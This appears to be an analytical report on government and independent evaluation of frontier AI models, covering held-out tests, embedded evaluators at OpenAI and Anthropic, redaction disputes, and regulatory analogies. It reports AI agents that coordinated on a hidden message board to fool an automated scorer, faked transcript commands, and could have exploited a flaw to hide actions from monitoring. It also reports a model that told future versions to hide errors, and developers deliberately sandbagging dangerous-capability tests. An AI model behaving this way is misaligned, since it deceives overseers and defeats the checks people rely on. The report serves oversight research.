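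A developer has to see an attack to repair the weakness it exploits. CAISI got ChatGPT Agent fixed within a day, which it could not have done by sending OpenAI only a score. But once a company has seen an attack, it can train its filters to stop that particular one. OpenAI used the same set of AISI's jailbreaks to improve its monitoring and to measure it. This is sensible engineering, but later success against those jailbreaks would be weak evidence that the monitoring stops new ones. Testers need new attacks to find out whether a repair works more generally.

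### Training to the test

A developer that knows the questions can train its model on them. If a model would correctly answer a share *p* of new questions and has learned the answers to a share *c* of the test, its expected score is *p* + *c*(1 − *p*). For example, a model that would otherwise score 50% on DualChem would score 55% if it had learned the answers to a tenth of the questions. A developer can also train on the questions by accident if someone copies them onto a public website.

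In tests of dangerous abilities, an accidental leak of questions tends to cause a false alarm. But a developer usually benefits from a low score on these tests and could deliberately hide a real danger. It could train the model to fail or refuse the questions the developer knows, while leaving the ability otherwise intact. If it did this with a share *c* of the questions, the expected score would fall from *p* to *p*(1 − *c*). For the best model on DualChem, doing this with a quarter of the questions would lower the score from 67% to about 50%, which would make the model look typical.

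Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software recognised the official test from details such as the speed and the position of the steering wheel, and the car reduced its emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when outsiders are testing its model and controls the system they are using. There seems to be no public case of a frontier developer rigging a government test in this way, but current arrangements would make it hard to detect.

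A company can game a test even if it knows only how the test is scored. For example, if testers measured only the share of harmful conversations that a classifier catches, a company could get 100% by flagging every conversation. The nuclear test also counted false alarms, so this would not have worked there.

### Held-out tests

The usual way to keep models from learning a test is to hold it out. Fenkell thinks governments need tests of their own because models learn widely distributed ones. However, testers can't easily hide questions from the developer of a closed model, because they have to send them to the developer's servers. Scale presumably did so for many of the 30 or so models it ran on DualChem. For the same reason, the ARC-AGI benchmark's makers tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and withheld their fully private questions.

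A developer can promise not to store testers' questions. OpenAI says it has given outside testers "zero-data retention where needed". But testers may have no way to verify that a company keeps such a promise, as Bucknall and colleagues point out.

Testers can check whether a developer has trained a model on test questions by keeping some in reserve and later comparing the model's scores on the two sets. If the government had used 300 of DualChem's questions from the start and saved the other 300, a much higher score on the first half would suggest that the developer had trained on it. For a model that scores around 50%, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about eight percentage points, so the comparison would catch training only if it covered roughly a sixth or more of the used questions. It would also use up the reserve, and someone would have to write new questions.

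### The mutual-privacy argument

Bucknall and colleagues call the underlying difficulty a mutual privacy problem. Each side has information that it wants to keep private and needs information that the other side has. If *P* stands for what one side wants to keep private and *R* for what it requires from the other, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator, there is a mutual privacy problem when

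*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅.

Each side needs at least one thing that the other wants to hide. With the nuclear classifier, the NNSA needed evidence about how Claude's filter worked but could not read users' conversations, and Anthropic needed to know what to look for but could not see classified material. The list of warning signs replaced the classified material, and the artificial prompts replaced the conversations. These substitutes were imperfect, as the false alarms showed, but they were good enough to build a useful classifier.

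Most proposals for deeper access protect only the developer. In many of them, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can see everything the testers do, so a developer that watches a whole test learns the questions. Developers do have some reason to watch, because they need to know that testers are following the agreed rules and keeping their computers secure. AISI's accident with escaped agents in July 2026 will have strengthened that argument.

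Bucknall and colleagues suggest several ways to test models while protecting each side's secrets. A neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets and tell each only what it needs to know. A federally funded research centre could perhaps do this in the United States, but developers would have to give up some control. Cryptography could in theory prove that a company is not recording a test, although they knew of no work on this. Secure hardware is more developed. In one demonstration, testers used it to run a benchmark without either side seeing all of the other's secrets, but the system handled only simple benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the testers. For now, an intermediary is the most practical of the three because it requires an agreement but no new technology.

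Outsiders cannot check a hidden test, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators, and that tests could be more open when they do not involve national security.

### Who sets the scope and the threshold

A company can weaken a test without knowing the questions if it influences what the test covers. When AISI attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI's policies defined what counted as misuse. Anthropic likewise gave testers its list of prohibited requests and the criteria for judging answers. This is a reasonable way to check whether a safeguard does what the company intended, but it cannot show whether the policy covers enough, because a model can answer a dangerous kind of request that the policy leaves out and still pass.

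Cooperation can also lead a government to study the subjects that a company prefers. Isaac and Larter say that the joint research focuses on areas where Google DeepMind's expertise can help. AISI continues to test the company's models for other dangers, so the agreement has not visibly narrowed its work. It could still do so if the same few specialists have to do both the joint research and the testing.

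A company that helps choose a pass mark after seeing its model's score has a temptation to choose one that the model passes. No public evidence shows this happening in joint government tests, but none of the three collaborations announced a pass mark in advance, so whoever publishes the results decides whether they are good enough. The government could avoid this by writing down, before anyone runs the model, what response each result would call for.

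Private assessors, including METR, need OpenAI's approval before they publish. Under OpenAI's published terms, anything they produce with an unreleased model counts as the company's confidential information. OpenAI says payment never depends on the result. Agreements with governments may differ from these terms for private assessors, but a government that accepted similar terms would need OpenAI's permission to warn the public about the company's model.

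### Which steps to share

Governments gain most from working with the developer when setting up the model and repairing its safeguards. The developer knows things about both that outsiders would take a long time to learn, and the government can share practice tasks or completed attacks without revealing its other tests. Governments also benefit from outside help in writing tasks, preferably from a company that has no model in the test and no large customer or shareholder with one. Few companies with the necessary skills are free of such ties, so a government may have to settle for a supplier that has them, such as Scale, and write some of the questions itself.

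The government should choose which harm to test for, set the pass mark, keep the held-out questions, interpret the results and decide what to publish. Some in industry accept much of this. Fenkell says the government "has to be the one" to analyse DualChem's results and make policy, and OpenAI wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems. The government should also run the final test itself or have an independent party run it, because whoever runs the test sees the transcripts and can notice cheating or a broken set-up.

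The developer should still be able to challenge the result. It may know that a low score came from a faulty setting, or that the scoring program rejected correct answers. The government can show the developer enough of the transcripts to explain the dispute and keep the remaining questions hidden. Once a test has become too easy for current models, the government can release its questions so that developers and independent scientists can look for mistakes in them. It should hold back any that would help someone build a weapon.

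## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

Even a well-designed joint test starts with a model the company has decided to hand over. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. They can also examine models the company never plans to release, and how it trains and supervises its models. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let embedded evaluators in.

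Some risks arise before there is a finished model to test. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A tester who receives only the final checkpoint can look for that habit but cannot check whether training rewarded it.

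Other risks arise when a company uses its models internally. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on a research model. OpenAI said it had never intended that model for production, so pre-release testing would not have covered it.

From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its agents. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The flaw was in OpenAI's own systems, so testers with access only to the model would probably not have found it. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities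 that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

Apollo Research also argues for outside assessment of training runs. A developer may be unable to prove a claim about its training without publishing secrets, but an outsider can review the secret material and publish only the conclusion. Apollo accepts that developers understand their own training runs better than outsiders could. But it argues that detecting scheming, where a model secretly works against its developer's aims, takes a different kind of expertise, and that one team of specialists could serve several developers. Apollo would get more work if companies accepted this argument. It concedes that the plan fails if only one developer cooperates.

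### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that outsiders can learn a lot from access arranged at short notice. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days on its premises. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for two days each time.

They had to answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. The first six resembled questions that METR had earlier proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which might have given the company an excuse but proved useful. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, whose creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot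 be broken into by the required route. Agents given impossible tasks had a strong reason to look for ways to cheat.

Several of METR's earlier questions were out of scope, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response to the attack. Studying training and assessing safeguards are two of the main reasons to place evaluators inside a company, so the investigation did not test the strongest part of the case for doing so.

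A New York Times report, republished by The Indian Express as *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, says that OpenAI limited the scope of the investigation to the single week of the attack. The investigators give a slightly different account, in which the formal period ran from 26 June to 13 July but nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May and their compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

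The investigators could not send prompts to the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could use GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without the usual safeguards. That model had powered the other 5% or so of the agents. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

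In six days, they learned that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* had reported that the aim was to steal the test's solutions. Fooling the scorer is more worrying, because agents that can do so could appear to pass tests they had failed.

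The investigators would have published a much weaker report if OpenAI had held them to the original two days instead of letting them return. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and on the third visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, including some they had already seen.

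OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. The investigators wrote that, apart from cases noted in the text, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But it limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Their private report had more than a hundred, so they paraphrased some of the rest.

The evaluators also admitted that some of their decisions while drafting the report and negotiating redactions were affected by a worry that being too hard on OpenAI would discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They stand by their conclusions. A rule about redactions would not remove this kind of pressure, because evaluators would still need companies to keep inviting them.

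### From pledges to contracts

Companies had already let METR examine more than individual products. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company provided its most capable internal models and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could publish.

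The September pledges went further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic's example and promised evaluators "employee-like access". At the end of the month, executives of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR reported that it included a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator on safety practices.

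Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that evaluators at Anthropic are to observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

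OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo will investigate whether models covertly work against their developer. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce, a research laboratory, will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's behaviour late in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models' internals, will help monitor and debug training runs.

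METR seems to have a fair amount of freedom within its assigned run. It can set its own priorities, query checkpoints, and read records from training and monitoring. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let it test the monitoring system again. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had said then that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

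OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise, and thinks the company appears to be retreating from it. OpenAI called this a first phase in its announcement, so the terms may improve.

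### What Apollo can see and say

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

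The third claim is hard to establish because a single counterexample anywhere in the records of OpenAI's internal use would disprove it. Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods, so at best it can conclude that it found no attempts within them. The third claim also depends on the fourth, because if a model can hide its reasoning, records without suspicious reasoning are only weak evidence that it behaved well.

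Apollo will get relevant code and data, along with the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the available reasoning and rewards. It will also be able to query intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold material if providing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

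OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If another employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Apollo will publish two reports, the first on incentives in training and the second on tests, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding makes the company look bad. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

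The rules on conversations are stricter. Apollo can publish information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a team ignored a warning from the monitoring system. If Apollo finds the warning and the team's response in the records, it can report them, subject to redaction. If the records are missing or outside its access, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's claim. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusion, but readers would presumably not learn what the engineer said.

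This rule is sensible in that an employee may be mistaken or pass on gossip. But it gives the company the most control over the kind of information that evaluators go inside the company to get. A company has little reason to keep a written record of a decision to ignore a warning.

These terms give assessors much less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

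Ordinary employees do not see everything either, as the deactivated research model shows. But they can usually ask a colleague a question without clearing it first, and they come across problems that nobody thought to list. Evaluators who see only what they request can miss those problems. Evaluators also need the right to tell the public what they found, which employees normally lack, because an employee's access would be of little use to outsiders if it came with an employee's duty of confidentiality.

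Apollo calls the pilot an ambitious first step. If its six staff work full-time, they will have about 500 working days in total, compared with at most 18 for the three Hugging Face investigators. Even so, *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities*, which Apollo published on 1 October, argued that embedded evaluators need persistent access. A four-month visit can cover a training run or two, but OpenAI will keep training models after the evaluators leave.

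### The dispute over publication

By October Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, but their pledges had suggested they would seek less control. In September OpenAI had said that assessors should have "editorial independence", which is hard to reconcile with those demands unless it meant only independence in reaching conclusions.

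Some facts are both commercially valuable to the companies and necessary for judging a risk. Details of a new training method could help a competitor, but they could also explain why a model learned to hide its mistakes. A developer that redacts such details may be protecting its investment, avoiding embarrassment or both. Apollo's contract forbids redactions made only to hide bad news, but readers can't check the motive and have to rely on Apollo to object.

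The three arrangements at OpenAI in 2026 differ most in what evaluators can reveal about redactions:

| | Hugging Face investigation | Monitoring pilot | Apollo assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Three people, six days | Two people, three weeks | Six people, four months |
| Contact with staff | Nine researchers, on request | Some technical staff | Employees approved by OpenAI |
| What OpenAI can redact | Any non-public information beyond the basic terms | Sensitive information | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
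| Can evaluators disclose redactions? | Yes, and say whether they matter | No | Yes, and explain their effect |

The monitoring pilot gave evaluators deep access to code and documents but the weakest right to publish. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. Both researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood expect more transparency in future evaluations. Apollo's terms are better on transparency.

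The negotiators also discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer would make it harder to steal secrets, but also harder for a worried employee to speak freely. The ban on working at two companies would weaken part of Apollo's case for outside evaluators, since one team could then work with several developers only one at a time. A firm could assign separate people to each company, as accountants and lawyers do, but there are few specialists.

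### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the company told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

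OpenAI says the three researchers violated its policies on handling sensitive information. Its first statement, given to the Wall Street Journal and quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, said they had mishandled information outside established procedures. A later note, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described. The company denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors.

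OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule while doing useful work with an evaluator. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI still included METR among the four organisations it chose in November, but for a narrower assessment than METR had wanted.

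The dismissals may still make evaluators' work harder. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. An employee who has seen the company's main contact with METR lose his job might sensibly say as little as possible to Apollo, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissal. Written rules on what employees may share with evaluators would reduce the uncertainty and give the company a clearer case against anyone who broke them.

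### From access to evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that outside evaluations produce useful results, now that the main companies have promised access. The Hugging Face investigation shows how much work it takes to turn access into evidence.

The investigators first checked whether their records were complete. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the agents' board and tried to trace each one to the transcript in which an agent had written it. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, though many transcripts were missing small parts. A sample of 100 cannot support a much higher figure. Even if the investigators had traced every sampled message, agents missing from the data could still have written up to 3% of the board's messages, by the 3/*n* rule.

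The records could also be false. Agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. The investigators found only small experiments, but they might have missed a more carefully made fake.

Interpreting the records was harder still. The three investigators had six days, and to read everything, each would have had to get through about 70 transcripts a day, many of them millions of tokens long. So they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using credits from OpenAI worth about $400,000. These agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk told the New York Times that the AI analysis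 was "very credulous". GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

More time would help with much of this, because Apollo's six people could read more transcripts themselves and check more of their tools' output. Using analysis models from a different developer would also help, but OpenAI would have to let its data leave its own systems, which seems unlikely. Even good evidence about past behaviour may be a poor guide to behaviour in new situations. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is difficult to make sure results apply much beyond the settings evaluators tested.

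Readers of an evaluation need to know how much confidence it can support. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposes four assurance levels for this purpose. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

Apollo's assessment looks closer to the bottom of that scale. It covers training and internal use as well as finished models, but it lasts a limited time, and OpenAI controls which employees Apollo sees and, in part, which records. The assessment can reveal problems that OpenAI has overlooked or is willing to disclose, but it gives much weaker protection against a company that sets out to hide something. This matters even if OpenAI is honest, because the public wants outside evaluators partly so that it does not have to take the company's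 word.

### Who selects and pays the evaluator

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one evaluation contract, but a damaging report could also hurt its sales of services built on Anthropic's models.

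Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. Anthropic would not pay them a fee, but it would still choose its evaluators. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three assessments that METR did without any company's involvement, all of DeepSeek or Qwen models, whose weights are public. To assess an unreleased closed model, METR needs an invitation from the company, even though it accepts no payment.

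How a company selects evaluators can also influence those it never hires. If it replaces an evaluator after a critical report, the others will notice and may choose safer questions or soften their language without being asked. OpenAI picked four organisations, which makes findings easier to compare and a single unfavourable report harder to hide. But it gave each a different task, so they cannot easily check one another's work.

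Goodfire works more like a contractor. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Outside specialists in this role can make training safer, but the public should not count their work as an independent check.

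A better arrangement would separate paying evaluators from choosing them. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a government body or an independent board could choose the evaluator and decide whether to renew its contract. The evaluator would have less to lose from a critical report, although it would still need the company's cooperation once inside. The developer could object to a person who had a conflict of interest or posed a security risk.

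### Could government staff do it?

Government officials serving as evaluators inside the companies would not depend on a developer for fees, and some already have security clearances. They could also compare what they saw at several companies without working for any of them. Developers would still fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, since officials sometimes leave for industry, but governments can restrict where their staff work next.

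The American testing centre could not place evaluators inside the companies on its present budget. A team of six at each of the five companies that have agreements with it would need 30 people, more than its whole budget pays for. AISI has more staff, but the White House's request in September to withhold new models from it suggests that the US government might object to British officials working inside American companies. In the EU, the independent experts whom the Commission can appoint under Article 92 of the AI Act have no clear right to work in the developer's office.

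Employees might also speak less freely to officials, because an official who hears about a possible violation may have to act on it, while a nonprofit evaluator can promise to use a remark only as background. The official's obligation to act could be an advantage if the violation is serious, but it would make casual conversations rarer.

Governments may have a stronger case for sending their own investigators after an accident. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and for a law requiring it after serious enough incidents. The investigators would have a fixed question and limited time, so a small staff could cover many companies. Developers can currently decline such an investigation. Representative Suhas Subramanyam,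 a Democrat who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, told the New York Times that even reporting an incident is still voluntary and that he wants to make it mandatory.

A government could also leave most of the evaluation to nonprofits and require copies of their full reports. After the monitoring pilot, the public had no way to learn what OpenAI had redacted, because METR and Redwood had agreed not to say. One or two officials with the right clearances could read the 61 pages, compare them with the published summary and object if a redaction hid a serious danger. They would need enough technical knowledge to recognise such a danger, but far less time than the evaluation itself takes. The public would still have to trust those officials, which is harder when they work for a centre that has stopped publishing its own findings.

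## Does the dependence on industry shrink over time?

On one view, governments will keep depending on developers because this dependence follows from the way companies build frontier models. On the other, every new regulator starts out dependent, and money, legal powers and experience will remove most of that dependence. Hardly anyone defends either view in full, but different authors argue for parts of each.

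### Why it might last

Brundage and colleagues argue most directly that governments will remain short of expertise. They reason that frontier models change fast, and that testing them requires deep specialisation and continuing access to private details. Most governments persistently struggle to build and keep such expertise at scale and to adapt it to new kinds of model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want private organisations to do most of the auditing, while governments set minimum standards, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones.

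Developers also gain practical knowledge by building the models, and that knowledge may stay with them. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the private organisations that learn most from inside access don't always have a reason to share what they learn. Its examples are oil companies' research on climate change and the information that auditors withheld in the Enron scandal. Hiring may not solve this. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. Members of both groups often move in the same social circles and think alike about which risks matter, so a government that recruits from this pool may gain the industry's skills but also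 overlook the same risks.

Even a government with highly skilled staff doesn't have the weights of a closed model, the records of its training or the logs of how the company uses it internally, because the company owns them. Strong legal powers don't fully solve this problem. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how bank supervisors can demand almost any document but still depend on the banks to collect and organise the material, because there is far too much for supervisors to do this themselves.

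These arguments concern different kinds of dependence. Because developers own their models, a government depends on the developer of each model it tests. If the government only lacks expertise, it needs private experts, who could work for a nonprofit such as METR and have no stake in the model.

### How far behind an evaluator falls

Testing methods could age quickly. If the length of task that models can do doubles every four months, an evaluator whose methods are *L* months old faces models that can do tasks 2^(*L*/4) times as long as when the methods were developed. The table also gives the factor for a doubling time of eight months.

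| Age of methods | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 12 months | 8 | 2.8 |
| 20 months | 32 | 5.7 |

The DualChem test was published twenty months after the partnership behind it was announced. The choice of column matters a great deal, and AISI's estimate for cyber tasks fell from eight months to 4.7 months within one quarter.

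The calculation assumes that the pace is steady, that the evaluator changes nothing for *L* months, and that task length is a fair measure of a model's strength. All three assumptions are doubtful. A model that can do tasks eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous. Evaluators also revise their methods as they go, and some methods go out of date much more slowly than others.

Measurements of task length are also unreliable for the newest models. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of at least 24, depending on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated. That difference equals more than 18 months of progress if task length doubles every four months. With an error that large, nobody can use the measure to tell whether an evaluator is six months or a year behind.

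The formula gives the pessimists only limited support, because the factor stays the same as long as the lag *L* does, however long progress continues. An evaluator who is always three months behind faces models 1.7 times as strong as the ones it prepared for, which seems manageable. Ageing methods therefore make a government permanently dependent only if it can't keep *L* short without the developer's help. Early access to models shortens *L*, and so do more staff and software that works with any model. But if progress speeds up so that the doubling time halves, the evaluator has to halve *L* to keep the factor the same.

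In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want companies to publish how long a system takes to build and how long it takes to check. They consider the gap between the two partly a choice, since competing companies don't allow the time that checking takes. Outsiders would need some way to verify the companies' numbers, but the numbers would at least replace guesses about *L*.

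### Why it might be a stage

The Institute for Progress attributes the weakness of the American testing centre mainly to a shortage of money. It estimates that the centre needs about the price of one F-35 fighter jet, and calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it gave AI testing the same share of its budget as the UK does. Some of the people needed for testing already work at the federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as assessors.

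*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that governments deal with ageing methods by paying for tests as a public good, as they do for NIST's measurement standards, and matching the spending to the rate at which models improve. The state would buy more tests if they became outdated faster. This could work, but it would commit a legislature to a budget that grows with the pace of a private industry.

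Public bodies can build some expertise. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on AI in policing, cites the national AI safety institutes as proof that a government can gather people who know how to evaluate general-purpose models. AISI's simulated networks support this claim.

Governments can also use legal powers instead of relying on developers' goodwill. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervision began by agreement among the banks and became binding only later. Some American states have started to make a similar change for AI. Kalkar and colleagues report that an Illinois law of July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028. California passed a law in September that lets the state designate qualified verification organisations, though no developer has to use one. Laws like these reduce developers'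 freedom to refuse access, but they also create more work for the same few evaluators.

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that much of the legal authority to test the AI that American agencies buy already exists. Federal purchasing rules let an agency demand prototypes and trials, and they require the seller to keep evidence that the product meets the contract. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which suits an agency with few experts. The rules also give agencies leverage over any developer that wants government customers. But an agency that checks whether a system does its job well learns little about whether the same model could help someone make a weapon.

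Ho and colleagues also show that a mandate achieves little without money. The Evidence Act of 2018 required agencies to evaluate their programmes with the resources they already had. The Treasury has over 100,000 staff, but fewer than five work full-time on evaluation. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 uses of AI in 2024 that could affect people's rights, but its 2025 evaluation plan mentions none of them.

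The best historical evidence for the optimists comes from Stein and colleagues, who studied nine industries. In several of them, including aviation, life sciences and nuclear cybersecurity, public bodies had continued access to companies' information, which made them more competent and helped them write more standardised guidelines. Over time, though, they handed some of their work to private auditors.

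### Aircraft certification

According to a Lawfare podcast, OpenAI's Sam Altman has proposed international oversight of AI resembling nuclear governance, while Google DeepMind's chief executive prefers something like FINRA, a private body that polices American securities firms under a public regulator. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of academic work, finds that researchers tend to recommend adapting such forms of oversight because AI is opaque, companies control it and its safety goals may be unclear.

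The clearest warning comes from aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can't check every part of a new airliner and so authorises the manufacturer's employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes how the FAA's oversight of Boeing's employees weakened. In 2012 an official investigation confirmed complaints by FAA staff that their managers ignored or overrode efforts to hold Boeing accountable. Oversight was especially weak in the supply chain, and in 2014 the FAA oversaw only 4% of the people doing certification work for it. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight software behaved in ways that Boeing had documented poorly. People at Boeing had noticed problems with the software, but media reports said managers discouraged them from reporting these.

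The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 still left most certification work with manufacturers, but it gave the FAA a say over which individuals do it. The act also requires the agency to check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on the most critical systems.

The FAA came to rely too much on the company it regulated, even though it had everything the optimists want for AI testing: decades of experience, legal powers and a large technical staff. An agency's competence can evidently decline after it has been built up, especially when delegation saves it money and its managers get on well with the company.

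The problem is harder in AI than in aviation. An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA certifies its design, but no American agency has to approve a frontier model. Airliner designs also stay in service for decades, so the regulator has time to learn them, and aviation engineers broadly agree on what counts as a failure.

### Bank capital

A bank knows its own loans better than any official does. From 2004 the Basel rules, written by an international committee of bank regulators, let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their assets were. A bank must hold more capital to absorb losses when its assets are riskier, so it has a reason to judge them safe, much as an AI developer has a reason to find its own AI model harmless.

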